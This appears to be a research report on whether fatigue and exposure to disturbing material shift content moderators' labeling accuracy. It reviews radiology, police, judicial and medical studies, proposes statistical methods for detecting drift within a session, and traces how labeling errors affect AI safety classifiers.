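A rise in the criterion would fit these results well, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favor that explanation because d′ showed no corresponding change. Experts wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women in the first 30 cases of the working day and 3.5% in cases 91 to 200. If an expert catches 80% of cancers at first and distinguishes cancer from healthy tissue equally well throughout, the rise in criterion needed to produce that drop, about 0.14, would also lower detection to 76%. That loss is well within the study's margin of error.

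A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women did find such a loss. Over the first 100 cases, radiologists detected 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, a relative drop of 5%, and made 10 fewer false recalls per 1,000, or one fewer cancer detected for every 50 false recalls avoided. The researchers couldn't rule out that radiologists had set difficult cases aside for later, and they had no data on cancers that screening missed.

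Breaks partly reversed the shift. English experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of a session after at least eight hours away, and 4.7% when the analysis also included sessions after shorter breaks. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had already reported that seven readers recalled more women in their first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The laboratory experiments did not show whether a drifting standard resets overnight. In mammography it mostly seems to, so comparing moderators' labels from early and late in the day is more worthwhile.

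Mammography is most like checking a random sample of posts for rare violations. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of women, and experts took a median of 36 seconds per case, not much longer than moderators take per decision. Mammography is a much weaker comparison for judging whether a joke is hateful, where two careful people may disagree about what the rule means.

### Police staff who classify child abuse images

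When British police seize a suspect's devices, staff decide whether each image shows a child, whether it is illegal and how serious it is. They are labeling harmful content under a written rule, so the results bear directly on how reliable such labels are.

*The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017) compared the decisions of one experienced researcher and four police employees who did not normally do this work. Each pair of coders had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common. The pairs agreed on 87% to 95% of them, but most images were legal, so a lot of that agreement would occur by chance. Kappa scores, which correct for this, ranged from 0.39 to 0.73, and only four of the ten pairs reached the usual standard of 0.61. The published percentages for the lowest-scoring pair imply that both coders flagged about 105 images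 and disagreed on whether to flag another 235.

Most of the difficulty came from uncertain ages and ambiguous context. All the police employees used the project's monthly counseling sessions, but nobody measured their distress or fatigue, so the study cannot show whether either contributed to the disagreements.

One coder's account suggests that her standard moved. She said she had flagged more images on one occasion than the time before and did not know why. She also worried about failing a child by leaving a borderline image unflagged, and thought she might have judged such images differently on different days. Concern for victims would lower a coder's threshold for flagging, whereas numbness should raise it. Kloess and colleagues also wonder whether seeing the worst of a suspect's collection changes how analysts judge milder images afterwards. If it does, the cause could be comparison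 with the worse images rather than strain.

Agreement was much higher (kappa = 0.91) in a second study, *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021), in which five analysts who do this work every day sorted 99 images into three legal categories of severity. Experience may have helped, but the task was also easier. Every analyst judged every image illegal, so legality, which had divided the first group, was hardly in question. The analysts still disagreed about age, and the lowest and highest estimates for an image were typically four to five years apart.

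The second study did not measure distress or fatigue either. One analyst put an image in the lowest category when the other four had chosen the highest, and the researchers thought this was probably a coding error. Fatigue might cause such an error, but a rested analyst might also type the wrong letter. Separate research, such as Strickland, Kloess and Larkin's *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts*, examines strain in this occupation.

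### Judges and their meal breaks

The best-known evidence that tired professionals decide differently comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Judges ruled for the prisoner in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and in almost none at the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65%.

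A parole hearing resembles content moderation in that the judge applies rules to a long series of cases and one decision takes less work than the other. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and favorable rulings took 7.4, and the written verdicts for refusals were about half as long. A tired judge who refuses parole is perhaps like a tired labeler who passes every post. But nobody knows which rulings were correct, so even a real decline in favorable rulings would not show that judges made more errors late in a session, because they might have been too lenient early on.

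Critics questioned whether the cases were comparable. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last in a session. The original researchers replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. However, Glöckner points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

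Glöckner also showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the pattern. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favorable ruling. Favorable rulings took longer, as they had in the real data, and the judge took a break rather than start a case that would run past the hour. With five minutes left, 12% of the favorable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavorable ones, so only about 13% of the cases that fit would be favorable. Cases that didn't fit moved to the start of the next session, which raised the favorable rate there.

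This explanation requires judges to guess how long the next case will take, and the original researchers said that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner's simulation still produced a smaller drop of about 15 percentage points without that foresight when he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had done. But his simulated judge started sessions with about 45% favorable rulings, not 65%, and he accepts that his account explains only part of the decline.

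Two of the original researchers later studied the same parole system with new data. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, examined 804 rulings and kept the cases at the end of each session. The chance of parole fell from about 60% to about 30%. On the standardized scale that Glöckner used, the effect is about 0.7, down from 1.96. Prisoners heard later were again less likely to have a lawyer, but the decline persisted after the researchers accounted for this. They also found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length.

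Some decline therefore seems likely in these courts, though its cause is unclear. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argued that the original effect was too large for any psychological mechanism to produce, but this argument is weaker against the new estimate. Legal writers have also cited the hungry judges to promote AI in court decisions, and Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects that the effect's validity is doubtful. Using the judges as evidence about moderators calls for at least as much caution.

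For researchers who study labeling, Glöckner's simulation is probably more useful than the parole figures. If moderators postpone long videos until after a break, the items they label just before the break will be shorter and perhaps more often acceptable. Their flagging rate would then fall during each session and rise again after each break, even if their judgment never changed.

### Decision fatigue in medicine

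*Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) describes decision fatigue as a gradual move toward decisions that take less mental effort. Earlier studies seemed to find it in prescribing. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites one study in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, and another in which they prescribed more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. The proposed reason is that a prescription satisfies the patient and ends the visit sooner than an explanation would.

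Prescription records show what a doctor prescribed, but usually not whether it was right. Patients who come at five in the afternoon may also differ from those who come at nine in the morning. A rise in prescriptions over the day may therefore come from the doctor, the patients or both, just as a fall in a moderator's flagging rate may come from the moderator, the content in the queue or both.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied staff at a national telephone service who give medical advice and judge how urgent each case is. Their work is closer to content moderation than an ordinary consultation is, because they sort a stream of unrelated cases. The researchers found no evidence of decision fatigue. They also criticize earlier research for analyzing existing records without a published analysis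 plan and for defining decision fatigue loosely. These weaknesses are serious because a researcher who can choose the outcome afterwards will often find one that changes during the day.

*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them about healthcare, and includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. Analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on mental shortcuts. Forecasts can be checked against actual earnings, so this is better evidence of error than a change in prescriptions. But analysts might leave the companies they know least until last, which could also explain the drop in accuracy, and forecasting profits has little in common with recognizing a threat.

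### Burnout and mistakes

Burnout is a lasting state of exhaustion and detachment from work, so it matches what moderators describe better than tiredness after one shift does. But *Errors in Radiology* discusses burnout by citing the experiments on accuracy after a working day and the study of overnight shifts. This research concerns fatigue and cannot show whether a burned-out radiologist makes more errors than a colleague who has worked the same hours.

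A survey that asked clinicians about both burnout and their own mistakes could easily mislead. People who feel like failures may remember more of their errors or judge them more harshly, even if they made no more than others. Mistakes can also cause burnout, since a doctor who has harmed a patient may lose sleep and confidence for months. The same problems would arise in surveys of moderators who blame themselves for letting a suicide note through. Comparing repeated surveys of moderators with their audit scores could help separate cause from effect, as long as the auditors did not know who was burned out.

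### Why experts at work may show no decline

Mammography experts control their pace and their breaks. Like crowd workers who can quit, they may stop when they feel tired, which could hide a decline. The results therefore show that experts can work for a long time when they choose to, but not what would happen if a manager made them continue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners that found limited evidence of a decline at a low or medium workload, but a decline developed at a high workload. A moderator who can't skip items and has to meet a quota is more like the busy screeners.

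Experts may also try harder when a real patient is involved. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists perform differently in experiments than in the clinic, where a missed cancer has consequences. This could help explain why Krupinski's readers got worse while the screening experts showed no clear decline. But the two groups also did different work, and half of Krupinski's cases had fractures, whereas very few of the screened women had cancer. Moderators' work is probably somewhere between an experiment and clinical practice, because their decisions affect real people but they seldom learn what happened to those people.

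The rise in criterion is the result most likely to transfer to moderation. It appeared in English screening data, would explain the Norwegian results, and agrees with most of the laboratory evidence. In moderation, though, it would add more misses for each false alarm avoided, because violations are more common in many queues than cancer is in screening. For the fresh labeler in the earlier example, who reviews 1,000 items of which 100 are harmful, a rise of 0.14 in the criterion would prevent about 28 false alarms and add three or four misses. That is one miss for every eight false alarms avoided, compared with one for every 50 in Norway.

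None of the radiology, court or medical studies can show how distress affects labels, because the people they tested did not look at abuse or violence all day. Police forces may already have much of the data needed to study this. In Britain's national database of child abuse images, an image's category is confirmed only after at least two analysts agree on it. If the system records when each analyst decided, researchers could check whether first decisions differ from the confirmed category more often the longer an analyst has gone without a break. If analysts also gave a short mood rating at the start and end of each shift, researchers could compare each analyst's decisions on good and bad days without showing anyone extra images.

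## Detecting a fall in accuracy within a labeling session

A company can use gold items to check whether its labelers become less accurate during a session, but one session almost never has enough of them. The company has to pool many sessions and plan them so that tiredness, upsetting material and learning don't all increase together. The methods for doing this come from heart surgery, factory inspection and ordinary crowd work. None of the studies below applied them to people labeling harmful content, so the studies don't show how fast moderators' accuracy falls.

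Nobody seems to have a good figure for how much accuracy falls as annotators tire. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates tired annotators to choose who should label the next item. Its literature review found no values for the effect of fatigue on performance in specific tasks, so the simulation uses assumed ones. In one example, performance drops by 2% at each of several thresholds, spaced about 50 annotations apart.

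### Planning the sessions

For a session of 400 items, a workable procedure is:

1. Build a pool of harmful and acceptable gold items, including many acceptable ones that look harmful. Have two experts label each item independently under the current policy.
2. Give each labeler the items in a different random order. In every block of 40, hide one harmful and one acceptable gold item at random positions.
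3. Record when each item appears and when the labeler answers it, along with every break, change of queue, bonus and comment from a manager.
4. Hold back feedback on gold items until the session is over.
5. Pool the sessions, then calculate the miss rate on harmful gold and the false-alarm rate on acceptable gold for each part of the session.

Showing items to each labeler in a different random order prevents a few hard items near the end from looking like fatigue. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) did this in a task related to moderation, in which people judged whether social media profiles were genuine or fake. Because the order varied, the difficulty of one profile could not explain a drop in accuracy at a particular point in the session. Crowd workers tended to become less accurate as they went on, which the paper attributes to fatigue, though boredom could produce the same decline.

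Improvement with practice can hide a later fall in accuracy. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that annotators speed up at the beginning of a session. It compares each person's first 25 tweets with the next 25 and leaves out later tweets, partly because some workers may have been tired by then. If new labelers improve over their first 50 items and then tire, their average accuracy could be the same in both halves of a session. Practice items before the session would reduce this problem.

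A study of drift has to delay feedback because feedback changes how people work. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested several standard ways to improve quality on a task in which crowd workers drew boxes around objects in images, and only gold items with regular feedback helped. That result is a good reason to give feedback in everyday work. Pay can also interfere with a study of drift. In *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions*, Yin and Chen argue that models of quality within a session should include outside influences such as bonuses as well as learning and boredom.

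The company needs separate rates for misses and false alarms because overall accuracy can hide a rise in the criterion, as in the earlier examples.

### Separating time at work from exposure

Comparing two halves ignores where in each half an answer came. A mixed-effects logistic regression uses the exact position and also allows for differences between people and between items. If p is the probability that a labeler gets a gold item right, the model is:

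log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × position + b₂ × exposure + b₃ × harmful + b₄ × position × harmful + b₅ × exposure × harmful + worker + worker slope × position + item

The left side of the equation is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 2.20 at 90% accuracy and 1.39 at 80%. Position runs from 0 at the start of the session to 1 at the end. Exposure is the number of upsetting items the labeler has already seen, in hundreds. "Harmful" is 1 for harmful gold items and 0 for acceptable ones.

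The worker term allows some people to be more accurate throughout, the worker slope allows some to decline faster, and the item term allows some items to be harder for everyone. The model treats all three as random draws from bell curves, which pulls extreme estimates toward the average. Without this, a labeler with 20 gold answers and two unlucky errors at the end could appear to have had a sharp drop in accuracy.

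With exposure held constant, b₁ is the change in accuracy over a session for acceptable items, and b₁ + b₄ is the change for harmful items. If b₁ is positive and b₁ + b₄ is negative, labelers make fewer false alarms and more misses as the session goes on.

Suppose a labeler starts with 90% accuracy on harmful items, a full session lowers the log-odds of a correct label by 0.5, and every hundred violent videos lower them by another 0.3. Accuracy would be about 85% after a full session of counterfeit listings and about 80% after an equally long session with a hundred violent videos.

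Researchers can estimate the effects of position and exposure only if the two vary separately, and in an ordinary queue they hardly do. If a fifth of the 400 items are violent and the order is random, a labeler will have seen about 40 violent items by the middle, give or take four, and 80 by the end. Researchers then couldn't tell whether a decline in accuracy came from labeling 200 items or from seeing 40 violent ones, and more sessions of the same kind would barely help.

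A better design would give half the labelers a block of violent videos followed by a block of counterfeit listings, and reverse the order for the rest. Each block of 200 items could include 50 hate speech comments, with the gold items hidden among them. After the first block, both groups would have labeled 200 items, but one would have seen 150 violent videos and the other none. The blocks should contain the same share of violations, since rarity alone can shift a labeler's criterion.

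Breaks can also help separate fatigue from exposure. Half an hour's rest may relieve tiredness, but the labeler has still seen the same videos. The company should assign break times at random, because people who choose their own breaks will often take them when they feel worst. Start times should vary too, or the end of the session will always fall in the late afternoon.

Total exposure may also be the wrong measure, because one appalling video could make the next five labels less accurate and have no effect after that. Adding a term to the model for whether any of the last five items was upsetting would test for this.

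### How many gold items it takes

With 400 items and 5% gold, each half of a session has ten gold items. Suppose accuracy is 90% in the first half and 80% in the second. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 10) = 0.158

A fall of 0.10 in accuracy is only 0.63 standard errors. A test at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1.96, so it would detect a fall of this size in roughly one session out of ten. A manager who compares a labeler's morning and afternoon scores will mostly see random variation.

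To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number of gold items needed in each half is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.10² ≈ 196

Detecting the fall in accuracy takes about 200 gold items from each half of the session, or 20 sessions. Detecting the same change in misses alone would take 40 sessions, because only half of the gold items are harmful.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the drop in accuracy is large and happens suddenly in the middle of the session. If accuracy instead fell steadily from 90% on the first item to 80% on the last, the two halves would average 87.5% and 82.5%, and the test would need about 800 gold items per half. The regression would make better use of the same answers, but it would still need far more than 200. Smaller drops are even harder to detect. A sudden fall from 90% to 87% takes nearly 1,800 gold items per half.

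The calculation also treats every answer as independent, although answers from one person tend to be alike. Stable differences between labelers matter little because each labeler is compared with themselves, but differences in how much they decline make the average fall harder to detect. If the average fall is 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 10 points between labelers, 20 labelers doing one session each would have about a 67% chance of revealing it. The company would need about 28 labelers to get back to 80%. Having one labeler do all 20 sessions would show only whether that person declines.

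Companies may already make about 5% of their questions gold, meaning questions with known answers, for good reasons unrelated to drift. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculated how many gold questions to include when each worker can answer only a limited number of questions. When a company uses gold questions to correct each worker's bias and then combines the corrected answers, the best number is roughly the square root of the total, or about 20 in 400. But their model concerns numerical estimates such as prices and assumes that each worker's bias stays constant. Twenty gold questions may be enough to show that a worker guesses too high, but not that the worker began to do so partway through a session.

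Raising the share of gold items to 20% would shorten the study in the original example to five sessions, but a fifth of the work would then produce no new labels.

### A running score for errors

A company can use the regression to find out, weeks later, whether its labelers' accuracy generally falls during a session. To get a warning while work continues, it could use a Bernoulli CUSUM (cumulative sum), a running score that rises after each error, falls slightly after each correct answer and triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, applied the method to deaths after heart surgery.

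The company first chooses an acceptable error rate and a worrying one, for example 10% and 20%. The points for each answer are the logarithm of how much more likely that answer is at the worrying rate:

error: ln(0.20 / 0.10) = +0.693

correct answer: ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.118

The score starts at zero and never goes below it. Without this floor, a labeler who did well all morning could build up a large negative score, and many afternoon errors would pass before the total looked bad. For eight gold answers, the score could develop like this:

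| Gold answer | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 |
| 2 | Error | 0.69 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.58 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.46 |
| 5 | Error | 1.15 |
| 6 | Error | 1.84 |
| 7 | Correct | 1.73 |
| 8 | Error | 2.42 |

Whether this should trigger an alarm depends on how many false alarms the company will accept. (Here a false alarm is a warning about a labeler who has not changed, not a wrongly flagged post.) Steiner and colleagues set the threshold by calculating the average number of cases before an alarm, both when performance is normal and when it has worsened. Their method gives the following averages for the score above:

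| Threshold | Gold answers before an alarm at a 10% error rate | Gold answers before an alarm at a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 180 | About 32 |
| 3 | About 630 | About 53 |

The eight answers would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 2 but not at 3. With 20 gold items per session, a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about once in 32 sessions and takes nearly three sessions to detect a doubled error rate. In the surgical example, the threshold allowed one false alarm in about 9,600 patients, or roughly nine years of operations. At that threshold, it took 215 patients on average to detect a doubling of the odds of death.

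The average wait before a false alarm can be misleading because waits vary widely. Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, therefore uses the median, found by simulation. In one example, with a normal defect rate of 1%, half of the false alarms came within about 410 parts, but some took more than 1,700. With the R package cusum, which is free software for monitoring hospitals, the user instead chooses an acceptable chance of a false alarm, such as 5%, over a fixed number of cases, and the program finds the threshold by simulation. A company could use this to limit false alarms per labeler per month.

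A CUSUM that restarts every morning would rarely detect a decline that begins after lunch, because the second half of a session has only ten gold items. The company could instead keep a separate score for second-half answers and carry it over from day to day. With a threshold of 3, this score would take a little over five sessions to detect a doubled error rate. Missed harmful posts and wrongly flagged acceptable posts also need separate scores, each with its own normal error rate. Otherwise a labeler who makes more of the first error but fewer of the second may never trigger an alarm.

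The difficulty of the items also matters. In Steiner and colleagues' data, trainee surgeons were given easier patients, of whom 2.5% died, compared with 6.6% of patients overall. A simple CUSUM signaled that the trainees were doing unusually well. That signal disappeared when the points depended on each patient's risk, and so did an apparent decline in an experienced surgeon's results.

The same adjustment works for gold items. Suppose the company wants to detect a doubling of the odds of an error. On an easy item that 2% of labelers normally get wrong, an error adds 0.67 to the running score and a correct answer subtracts 0.02. On a borderline item that 40% get wrong, an error adds 0.36 and a correct answer subtracts 0.34. The company should estimate the difficulty from earlier answers by rested labelers. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons could exaggerate a patient's risk, knowingly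 or not, and so always seem to do better than predicted. A labeler who rates an item after getting it wrong might likewise exaggerate its difficulty.

An alarm doesn't identify the cause. Crowder applied a CUSUM to past test results for an electronic part and found a cluster of four failures among 61 parts, but the problem did not persist. For surgery, Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent expert examine the cases behind an alarm. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) marks the period from the last time the score was zero until the alarm, which shows the expert where to start. In a labeling team, the expert might find several errors under a rule that changed that week, in which case the labeler needs an explanation of the new rule rather than a rest.

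### What answer times can add

Answer times are available for every item, not just the gold ones, so a change could show up in them much sooner than in errors. But a change in speed is hard to interpret. Hata and colleagues' crowd workers became faster while staying about as accurate. *Social Turing Tests* found that the time spent on a profile was a poor guide to accuracy. Experts were more accurate than crowd workers in two comparisons, but they were faster in one and slower in the other, which used Facebook profiles.

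A labeler who is learning can be expected to speed up most on routine items, still pause over difficult ones and remain accurate. One who avoids upsetting material should speed up mainly on graphic items and make errors by missing small visual details. One who is making little effort should speed up on difficult items until they take hardly longer than easy ones, and become less accurate on them. These patterns can overlap, since a labeler may be learning one policy while avoiding the worst images under another. Slower answers are also ambiguous, because a distressed labeler may slow down in order to stay accurate.

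Long runs of the same answer are another possible warning sign. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* treats runs of five or more as a tentative sign that an annotator has stopped thinking about each item. That cutoff would not work in most moderation queues. If a labeler correctly flags 10% of items in random order, the average run is between five and six answers long. A company should compare a labeler's runs with those that the labeler's own flagging rate would produce by chance.

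In *Instrumenting the Crowd*, Rzeszotarski and Kittur used a program to record clicks, scrolling, mouse movements, key presses and pauses, as well as time, while crowd workers did three tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They give the example of two people tagging a picture. One types two tags without a pause, while the other looks at the picture, types a tag, scrolls back to check and then types the second. The log shows this difference, which may not be visible in the finished tags.

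In one task, 21 people submitted 185 lists with the nouns marked. A model used scrolling, mouse movement and a discrepancy in recorded times to predict whether a list would reach 80% accuracy. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 63% for always predicting success. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy scores was 0.33, and it rose to 0.89 when the model's inputs also included the worker's identity.

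That jump is a problem for detecting fatigue this way. Most of the predictable variation seems to have been between careful and careless people, whereas detecting fatigue requires predicting changes within one person's shift. Rzeszotarski and Kittur did not test whether a change in one person's behavior predicts a change in that person's accuracy. A moderation company could test this with its existing gold items by adding to the regression how far each labeler departs from their own usual speed and scrolling.

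The study does show why a company should do its own timing. Mechanical Turk's recorded time for the noun task was off by an average of 21 seconds, for a task that took only 73 seconds. Workers often accept several tasks and leave them open while they finish others. For a video, the log should also show how much the labeler played, since someone who answers a 60-second clip after 20 seconds may have been careless or may have seen the violation in the first few seconds.

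### Models that let accuracy change

Researchers have also built models that estimate a worker's accuracy at each moment. A plain running average does this poorly because it responds more slowly as answers accumulate. After 200 answers, another error lowers it by at most half a percentage point.

Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, give the example of two workers who each get five out of ten answers right. Alice alternates between right and wrong. Bob gets most of the early answers wrong and the last four right. They have the same average, but Bob is the better bet for the next item. To capture this, the model gives each worker a hidden state x that changes from one answer to the next:

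xₜ = c + φxₜ₋₁ + random noise

A worker in state xₜ answers correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−xₜ)). The parameter φ controls how much the last state affects the next, and the state eventually settles at c / (1 − φ). Suppose a labeler begins at 90% accuracy (x = 2.2) with c = 0.14 and φ = 0.9. Ignoring the noise, accuracy falls to about 84% after ten answers and eventually settles at 80%.

Jung and colleagues tested the model on crowd workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. The 63 workers averaged 163 labels each, and each worker's first ten labels were used to fit that worker's model. For most workers, the model was better than running accuracy at predicting whether the next label would be correct. When it could skip low-confidence predictions, its accuracy rose from 65% to 82%, though it made fewer predictions.

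The test used only items with known answers. In a moderation queue with 5% gold, gold items come about 20 items apart. If φ is 0.9 from item to item, the correlation from one gold item to the next is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the last gold answer is a weak predictor of the next. Collecting ten gold answers to fit the model would also take half a session. With fixed values of c and φ, the equation doesn't account for a labeler's accuracy recovering after a break, so a version for studying fatigue would have to add that effect.

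*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) describes a way to track annotators' accuracy without gold items. The method, a particle filter, keeps many guesses about each annotator's current accuracy. As new labels arrive, guesses that fit them well gain weight, and all the guesses shift a little in case the annotator has changed. The program uses the resulting estimates to decide whom to ask next. Donmez and colleagues report that the method tracked true accuracy quite well and produced better labels than a majority vote of all annotators.

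Jung and colleagues object that these results came entirely from simulations. The method also treated each worker's state as drifting at random from its last value, which corresponds to c = 0 and φ = 1 for everyone. Real workers did not seem to behave that way. Without gold items, the method may also miss a drift that most labelers share, just as a majority vote would. These models may help fill the gaps between gold items, but they can't replace the gold items.

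### When gold items or missing workers mislead

Labelers may recognize gold items, especially if the same ones return every week or colleagues share them. Suppose a labeler recognizes half of the gold items and always gets those right. A real fall from 90% to 80% will look like a fall from 95% to 90%, and detecting it will take about 430 gold items per half-session instead of 200. If labelers answer familiar gold items much faster than new ones of similar length and difficulty, the company should replace the familiar items.

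Wrong answers in the gold set also make a fall in accuracy harder to detect. If one answer in ten is wrong, a labeler who is truly 90% accurate will score 82%, and one who is 80% accurate will score 74%. The apparent fall shrinks from 10 points to 8, so the test needs about 420 gold items per half. The company also penalizes labelers for some correct answers. It is better to keep the difficult items on which experts agree after discussion, and to check the whole set whenever the policy changes. Removing every item that experts dispute would make the gold set cleaner but too easy, since a rise in criterion shows up first on borderline posts.

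A decline in accuracy can also go unnoticed when people quit because they are tired, as may have happened with Hata and colleagues' crowd workers. The company can't recover the missing answers statistically, but it can calculate how bad they would have to be to change its conclusion. It can also pay people for the whole session even if they leave early, ask them why they stopped, and compare their last few answers on gold items with their earlier ones.

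Gold items also add to the harmful content that labelers see. If 10% of the queue is harmful and half of the 20 gold items are, a labeler sees about 48 harmful items in a session instead of 40, an increase of 20%. This increase could affect the labeler's criterion. Raising the share of harmful gold items to measure distress more quickly may also cause more distress.

Auditing ordinary items afterwards avoids this, because labelers see nothing extra and have no gold items to recognize. The company takes a random sample of items that labelers have already judged, and experts who can't see the original labels decide on the correct ones. The experts have to review about 1,000 items from such a queue to get 100 harmful ones, so the company should limit their exposure as well. Sampling more of the items that a classifier rates as likely violations would reduce the number, but the analysis would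 have to correct for the uneven sampling. In both kinds of study, companies could also replace graphic video with written threats or nonviolent violations where these test the same judgment.

### Monitoring that adds to the strain

Moderators have said that constant accuracy checks can be as stressful as a quota, and a drift alarm could make this worse. Suppose 200 labelers each answer 20 gold items a day and nobody's accuracy changes. The company would get about six false alarms a day with a CUSUM threshold of 3, and more than 20 with a threshold of 2. If each alarm led to a warning or lost pay, many people would be punished for bad luck, and the rest would have reason to worry.

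Punishing labelers for mistakes on gold items would also spoil the data. Labelers who fear dismissal may work harder on anything that looks like a test, share the answers, skip difficult posts or hide their exhaustion. Their error rate on gold items may then be quite different from their rate in ordinary work.

A safer response to an alarm is to offer the labeler a paid break or a different queue and have an independent reviewer check the recent labels. Managers may need to know that accuracy on a queue falls after three hours, but they rarely need the names of the labelers whose scores fell. If one labeler keeps making serious errors, the reviewer can look at the posts before anyone decides what to do. Steiner and colleagues mention retraining and mentoring as possible responses when surgeons' results get worse.

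Detailed behavioral logs can also expose private information. Rzeszotarski and Kittur point out that a logging program can send sensitive information without alerting the user, and their workers had to press a button to submit the log. They also cite research that used similar records to predict a person's age and cognitive impairment. A company that collects mouse movements to detect tiredness could therefore learn about a labeler's health. It should record only what the analysis needs, delete the raw logs quickly and let people refuse without losing work. Consent means less when the person asking for it also decides whose contract to renew, so it would be better for an outside research group to hold the data.

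A company could test whether sending accuracy alarms to managers harms labelers. It could randomly assign teams to one of two arrangements with the same gold items and alarm thresholds. In one, alarms would go only to the labeler and an independent reviewer, and in the other they would also go to the manager. If labelers in the second group reported more distress or quit more often, that would be evidence that managers' access to the alarms adds to the strain.

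## How labeling errors carry over into safety classifiers

Labelers' mistakes can make a safety classifier miss harmful content, but where the mistakes fall often matters more than how many there are. Training can average out much of the scattered error, but not the error that results when most labelers miss the same kind of content. If the people who labeled the test set missed it too, the company may never find out. None of the studies below measured labelers' distress or fatigue, so the evidence covers only the last step, from wrong labels to a worse model. The error rates in the calculations are invented for illustration.

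### Where people's labels enter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service. Annotators labeled text from OpenAI's traffic, and auditors checked samples of their work. The researchers regularly discussed cases where annotators and auditors disagreed, then clarified the instructions. If tiredness had caused some of those disagreements, the researchers might have rewritten a rule that was already clear.

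The classifier also helped choose what people labeled. Only 3.4% of randomly sampled texts broke any rule, so the researchers favored texts that the current model rated as harmful or could not classify confidently. About 40% of the texts chosen this way broke a rule. This makes better use of each label, but it gives annotators roughly twelve times as much harmful text and probably many more borderline cases. It can also make early mistakes persist. If annotators label a certain kind of threat as harmless, the next model will do the same and pick fewer examples of it for labeling. Some random sampling continued, which would still catch a few of these examples.

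*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's first classifier of chatbot conversations. Meta's in-house red team, people who normally probe models for weaknesses, labeled 13,997 prompts and responses for it. Only 89 of the prompts were labeled as suicide and self-harm. If one exhausted labeler had wrongly marked another 20 self-harm prompts as safe, nearly one in five prompts in that category would have had the wrong label.

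A classifier scores each item and flags those that reach a chosen threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each label in its prompt classifier, using data held back from training. Wrong labels in that data would shift the thresholds even if every training label were right.

### What models have taken over

Models now do much of this labeling. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers, so each text in effect came already labeled. Outside contractors still supplied the pool of harmless material.

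OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from labeled examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy as input along with the item to be classified, so a developer can change a rule without collecting new labels. The approach comes from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than these models.

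Safety classifiers are also evaluated against trusted labels. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model matched the trusted labels under every policy at once for 46.3% of items. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the labels. If each item had five policies, and each trusted label independently had a 95% chance of being right, a perfect model would match all five labels on only 77% of items.

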